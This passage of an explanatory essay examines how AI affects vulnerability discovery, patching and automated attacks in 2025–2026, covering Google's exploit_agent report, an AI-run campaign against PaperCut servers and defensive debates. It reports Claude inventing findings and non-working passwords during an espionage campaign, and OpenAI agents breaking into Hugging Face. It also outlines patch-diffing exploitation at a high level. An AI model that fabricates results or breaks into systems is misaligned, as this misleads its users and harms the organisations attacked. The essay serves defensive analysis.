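Anthropic's position in 2026 was closer to the second case. When it announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That figure makes the problem look worse than it was, because it was an early count and fixes take time. But David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the industry already had a backlog of flaws it did not fix. "We’ve never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he said.

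The backlog of unfixed flaws was still growing at Black Hat 2026, a year after Hyppönen's keynote. Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said flaws were piling up "higher than they’ve ever been stacked before", according to E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*. In October, Microsoft's annual security report described a near-term period in which attackers benefit from AI before defenders do (Markovic, 2026, *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*). Microsoft expects known but unpatched flaws to accumulate for several years, and thinks well-funded attackers may stockpile zero-days. It also expects the number of publicly catalogued flaws to reach a record of about 72,000 in 2026.

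Fixing flaws is slower partly because it involves more people. The researchers interviewed by LSU point out that somebody has to confirm a reported flaw is real, understand code whose developers may have left long ago, and test that the fix does not break anything else. Lawyers and business partners may need to approve the release. Sometimes the flaw is in the program's design, and removing it means rebuilding that part.

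AI has added to this work by producing large numbers of reports. The open-source project cURL closed its bug bounty in January 2026, and in April HackerOne stopped taking new reports for its Internet Bug Bounty because the volume had overwhelmed the people who check and fix flaws. Risky Bulletin warned that developers were spending so long separating real flaws from worthless reports that patches could start to arrive late. Attackers don't have this problem because they need only one working exploit and can discard the failures.

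AI can also write fixes. Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by the time CERT-EU wrote about it, and CERT-EU's own system drafts a patch for every flaw it confirms. But 72 fixes are very few compared with 10,000 flaws, and an AI-written patch can introduce new flaws. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because writing a patch often requires understanding the whole system. One expert interviewed by Goldman (2026) in April expected defenders to be unready for this race for at least another year. So defenders are ahead of attackers in finding flaws, but they find flaws much faster than they fix them.

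### Getting patches installed

Attackers are furthest ahead in the last step. They can work out what flaw a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after the update, and AI makes the comparison much faster. The unattended attack that Google reported in November 2026 relied on this method.

Large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install patches, according to CERT-EU, because they have to test each update and prepare to reverse it. In 2018, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, so even a slow organisation could often patch in time. Google estimates, in a figure cited by CERT-EU, that exploitation in the latest period began on average seven days before the patch came out. An organisation that still takes 30 to 60 days to patch would now be exposed for 37 to 67 days.

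The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days used secretly for months can pull it below zero. A negative average therefore does not show that attackers usually strike before the patch. But Microsoft also found that the median time from the discovery of a flaw in the wild to a working attack had fallen to well below 24 hours, so a 30-day routine is too slow.

More discoveries make this worse in the short run, since each fix is another update for a clinic or a bank to test. In the year to June 2026, attackers got in through flaws in public-facing software in 24% of the intrusions Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 15% a year earlier. Phishing, which patches don't prevent, rose from 7% to 23%.

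Schneier suggests that AI could shorten the delay by testing updates in a simulated copy of a customer's systems. He and Raghavan expect the defence to win "eventually, probably", after what may be a few years of constant hacks. Lawfare also forecasts that defenders will struggle with tens of thousands of AI-discovered flaws before any AI defence prevails. Phones, browsers and large internet services should do best because their makers can update them quickly. Owners rarely update the software in cars, fridges and electrical transformers, and sometimes can't. Schneier and Raghavan would put such devices behind a strict, constantly updated firewall to make their unpatched flaws harder for attackers to reach.

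## Have fully automated attacks arrived, and can only AI stop them?

Fully automated break-ins have probably arrived. In November 2026, Google reported on an AI system that studied new patches, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked websites that had not installed the patches, with no person directing those steps. But there is no good public evidence yet that a whole malware campaign has run without people and reacted when defenders blocked it, as Hyppönen forecast. AI is not the only way to stop automated attacks, although some are too fast for people to stop by hand.

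### "Good AI versus bad AI"

Hyppönen gave his fullest account of the argument in May 2023, in an interview with CSO (2023) at WithSecure's Sphere conference. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Security companies have automated their reactions to new attacks.
2. Attackers still run their campaigns by hand.
3. Cheap, widely available AI will let attackers automate too.
4. People will then be too slow to respond.
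5. So only "good AI" can stop "bad AI".

Hyppönen told CSO that attackers were still working "at human speed". He said "complete automation of malware campaigns" would come "in the next couple of months", but it did not. Later in 2023 he told Forcepoint that attackers "could have done it already". He ranked automated malware first among his worries for 2024 and told TNW that it "would turn the game into good AI versus bad AI".

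The claim that only AI can stop automated attacks is the weakest part of the argument. Hyppönen told CSO that AI was "mandatory" for security companies because they had no other way to keep up with the number of attacks. That is convincing for a company that has to sort hundreds of thousands of suspicious files a day, but it doesn't follow that a school or a bank needs AI to stop one fast attack. Hyppönen also listed plain automation, alongside machine learning and AI, as a way to keep up. A rule that disconnects an infected computer, for example, is automation without AI.

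Hyppönen acknowledged that WithSecure could not explain why its machine learning system blocked particular programs. When customers asked why it had blocked a program they had written, he said, "We can't answer. The machine says so." Staff could only check the program by hand and allow it. A defence that acts by itself will therefore sometimes block harmless software for reasons nobody knows.

### Attackers automated long before LLMs

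Attackers do only part of their work by hand. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, describes the history of automated attacks in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (3 September 2026). In 1988, the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, the number of computers infected with the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Nobody directed these worms after their release, so they were already fully automated attacks.

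But a worm can only do what its author programmed. SQL Slammer could not write a new exploit once owners patched the flaw it used. In more profitable attacks, people still make the choices. According to Hutchins, criminals often use automated tools to get into a company, then search the network by hand for passwords that give them access to more of it. He thinks a simple script could do most of this manual work, and that ransomware gangs haven't written one because they already succeed often enough.

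Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* says AI adds "broad delegated judgment at machine speed". Hyppönen's forecast depends on this kind of automation, because a campaign that reacts to defenders has to choose what to do next. The recent cases are best judged by how many of the choices people still made.

### AI attacks with people in charge

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in spying campaigns against about 30 organisations. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it.

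Outside researchers doubted parts of this account, and some questioned whether the attack was as autonomous as the percentage suggested. Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could use to check the account. It admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures AI's share of the work, not of the time. Suppose AI completes its part of an attack in one hour but has to wait two hours for each of five human decisions. The attack takes 11 hours, ten of them spent waiting for people. An attack like this still runs largely at what Hyppönen called human speed.

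In September 2026, Google described a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours (CyberInsider, 2026). But Google also said that month that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets, according to Riley (2026).

The best-documented case involved PaperCut, a program for managing printers in organisations. On 27 August 2026, its maker released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, a probably Russian-speaking attacker used AI to develop, test and use exploits for the same flaws, according to GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attacks by luring them to its own sensors. SC Media (2026) reported that the attacker went from an empty workspace to breaking into the first real victim in less than four hours, then sent out hundreds of AI agents.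 Ticong (2026) reported in *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* that the agents compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems, 204 of them belonging to educational organisations, in 48 countries.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, although Otto notes that the incident did not appear to have specific targets.

### Google's report on exploit_agent

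On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on exploit_agent, a system its researchers had found on an attacker's server that was open to the internet. The system used several LLMs to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. After identifying what a patch fixed, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

The same server held data stolen from victims, mostly connected with French media, entertainment and education websites. It also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a website's server. One script removed web shells that rival attackers had left. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a country.

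Accounts of the report differ on how much AI did without people. Otto describes an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, with no person involved at any stage. Inside IT's *KI-Agent entwickelt Exploits erstmals voll automatisch* (2026) claims only that AI turned patches into working exploits without human help. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop".

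In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's four authors, said the attacker had used LLMs to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. Inside IT's version is therefore too narrow, because the automation included the break-in. Otto's version may be too broad, because Vanderlee didn't mention automation after the break-in. A person may have run the other scripts on the server or decided what to steal.

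It is also unclear how many attacks succeeded, because Google did not say how many organisations the system had broken into, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). The stolen data suggests that at least some attacks worked, but the operator could have taken it with the other tools. The PaperCut campaign has therefore done more documented damage so far than exploit_agent, though it was probably less automated.

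### How close is exploit_agent to the forecast?

People built exploit_agent and set it up. Its settings included a comment instructing the user to enter the access keys for the AI services "right here, not in the chat". This is compatible with Hyppönen's forecast, because somebody has to launch any attack, and a fully automated one only has to run without direction afterwards. But the concentration of French victims suggests that a person chose the targets, or at least the type of target, which software would do in a fully automated campaign.

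The system attacked N-days, but Hyppönen's forecast of automated campaigns did not depend on zero-days. N-days also suit an LLM better. A patch shows which lines of code changed, and the software maker's notes often explain why, so the model can study a small amount of text instead of a whole program. According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may find working from patches more efficient than looking for zero-days.

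exploit_agent differs most from Hyppönen's scenario in how it reacted to defenders, if it reacted at all. In his scenario, the attackers' software would replace a blocked address at once. Press accounts of exploit_agent describe nothing like this. Vanderlee told Information Age that agents now "explore multiple attack paths" and "troubleshoot errors", but she was speaking of AI agents in general. Fixing an exploit that crashes is also easier than getting around a defender, because an error message often shows what went wrong, while a blocked attacker may not learn how the defender detected the attack.

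Attack systems of this kind are also easy to notice for now. They leave a lot of traces, and some of the exploits they write don't work. These flaws matter little to an attacker who wants to hit as many unpatched websites as possible before anyone responds, but they would be a serious problem in a long campaign against defenders who learn from each attempt. According to Matthews, Google expects the systems to become harder to detect and to need less human involvement.

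So exploit_agent probably automated the attack, but not the contest with defenders that makes up the rest of Hyppönen's scenario. It appeared about three and a half years after he said complete automation was a couple of months away.

### Are people too slow?

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that security teams would need more automated defences to keep pace. Pontus Johnson, a professor at the Swedish university KTH, made a similar point in July 2026, saying "Our human defenders can't keep up" (Widerberg, 2026, translated). The full headline of that article, *Efter nya cyberhoten*, recommends fighting AI with AI.

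Hutchins accepts that attacks are getting faster, but thinks AI is the wrong remedy. He cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike for "breakout time", the time an attacker takes to get from a first foothold to another computer or to greater access rights. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The average had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT's release, so he doubts that AI is the cause.

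He then points out that a company must also act on an attack once it has recognised it. Suppose a defensive AI judges an alert in one second, but the company takes 30 minutes to agree to disconnect the computer. By then, the average attacker has already moved to other computers. Letting its software disconnect the computer immediately would help this company, whereas buying a faster AI would not. Hutchins says that nearly all software for monitoring company computers can already do this without generative AI. He would use it for alerts that are almost never wrong, such as one for the theft of stored passwords, because staff can always reconnect a computer later.

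He would rather prevent the theft. Windows can keep passwords in a sealed-off area that an intruder can't read, and a network can stop office computers from connecting to one another when they have no reason to. These measures work equally well against slow and fast attackers.

His claim that AI attacks are "still extremely rare" has held up less well. He made it three days after the PaperCut campaign began and ten weeks before Google's report. He also relied on a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defences. He put the cost at about $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough to hire several human hackers instead. But the model's results were still improving as the institute let it do more work, and an attacker who uses one exploit on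 hundreds of servers, as in the PaperCut campaign, can spread the cost across all of them.

flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with his recommendations but makes the fair objection that he treats CrowdStrike's breakout times as solid while dismissing the 89% rise in attacks by AI users found in the same company's data. His case for prevention still holds, because a password that an intruder can't read is safe whatever the average breakout time is.

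Hutchins also argues that defensive AI has the harder job. An attacker's AI only has to find out whether each step worked. A defender's AI must locate the intruder and work out what they have taken, without shutting down anything the company needs. A wrong guess by the defender's AI can shut down a hospital's booking system, while the attacker loses almost nothing by guessing wrong. So even if attackers adopt AI widely, as Hyppönen expects, "good AI" won't necessarily win, and Hutchins calls the idea that it would "entirely unproven".

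Hultquist's own description of the attacks partly supports Hutchins. He said attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Installing patches fixes those issues, whether or not the defender uses AI.

Many of those who recommend defensive AI also sell it. On the day Google published its findings on exploit_agent, it published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post promoting its AI Threat Defense product. Anthropic used its espionage report to argue that defenders need Claude's abilities too. Hyppönen was working for WithSecure when he called AI mandatory. Their warnings may well be right, but these companies hold much of the evidence, and outsiders can rarely check it.

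Hyppönen, Hultquist and Hutchins agree more about speed than their slogans suggest, since all three want machines to handle at least some of the response. They differ on whether those machines need AI, and on how much a defender can achieve before the attack starts.

### One attack, step by step

The PaperCut case shows what each kind of defence can do. Suppose a school runs PaperCut on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. A patch comes out on Thursday, 27 August. The attacker starts work on Monday and within four hours has an exploit that works against a real victim.

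If the school installs the patch on Friday, the exploit fails. If it follows the 30- to 60-day routine common in large organisations, it will be unprotected for weeks. Even the Friday patch would be too late if attackers had already broken in while the flaws were still zero-days. The school also can't count on having four days next time, because researchers used LLMs to build working PaperCut exploits within a day of the announcement, and exploit_agent checked for new patches continuously. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google puts the realistic time for patching internet-facing systems at about 24 hours. A school that can't patch that quickly could take the server offline or set its firewall to block the attack until the patch is installed.

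Restricting access to a server is a defense that doesn't depend on speed. If only computers inside the school can connect to the server, a stranger on the internet can't send it the exploit. This would have worked even before the patch existed. Field Effect's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Chained in Active Attacks* (2026) therefore singled out servers reachable from the internet for urgent checks.

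Restricting access inside the network helps if an attacker gets in anyway. In one PaperCut intrusion, the attacker gained administrator rights over the victim's whole network within minutes. If the school's administrators never leave their passwords on the print server, and the server can't connect to staff computers, an attacker will find it much harder to go further.

If the school has taken none of these precautions, an attacker who gets in may be minutes from controlling everything. Software then has to disconnect the server without waiting for a technician to read the alert the next morning. A fixed rule is enough if the attacker does something plainly malicious, such as copying stored passwords. AI is more useful when the attacker does something unusual that no rule covers, although it may also disconnect a server that is only running a new backup. AI could have helped most if PaperCut's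 developers had used it to find the two flaws before the attackers did.
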